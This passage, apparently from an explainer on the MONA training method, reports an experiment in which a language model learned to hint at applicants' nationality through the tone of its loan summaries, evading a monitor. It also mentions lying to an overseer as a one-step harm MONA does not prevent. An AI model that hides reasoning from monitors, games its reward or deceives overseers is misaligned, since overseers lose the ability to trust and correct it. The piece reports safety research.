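Developers can't recover the lost performance just by basing approval on results. In another experiment, a language model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then used its own summary to decide whether to lend. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summary, and a monitor didn't detect the hints. MONA prevented this when approval was based on the monitor's judgement of the summary. The hints returned when approval was based instead on how well a separate, unchanging model made decisions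 from the summary.

MONA also does not prevent harm that takes only one step, such as a single persuasive lie to the overseer. It removes only the reward for long-term scheming, so a model that acquired a long-term goal in another way might still pursue it.
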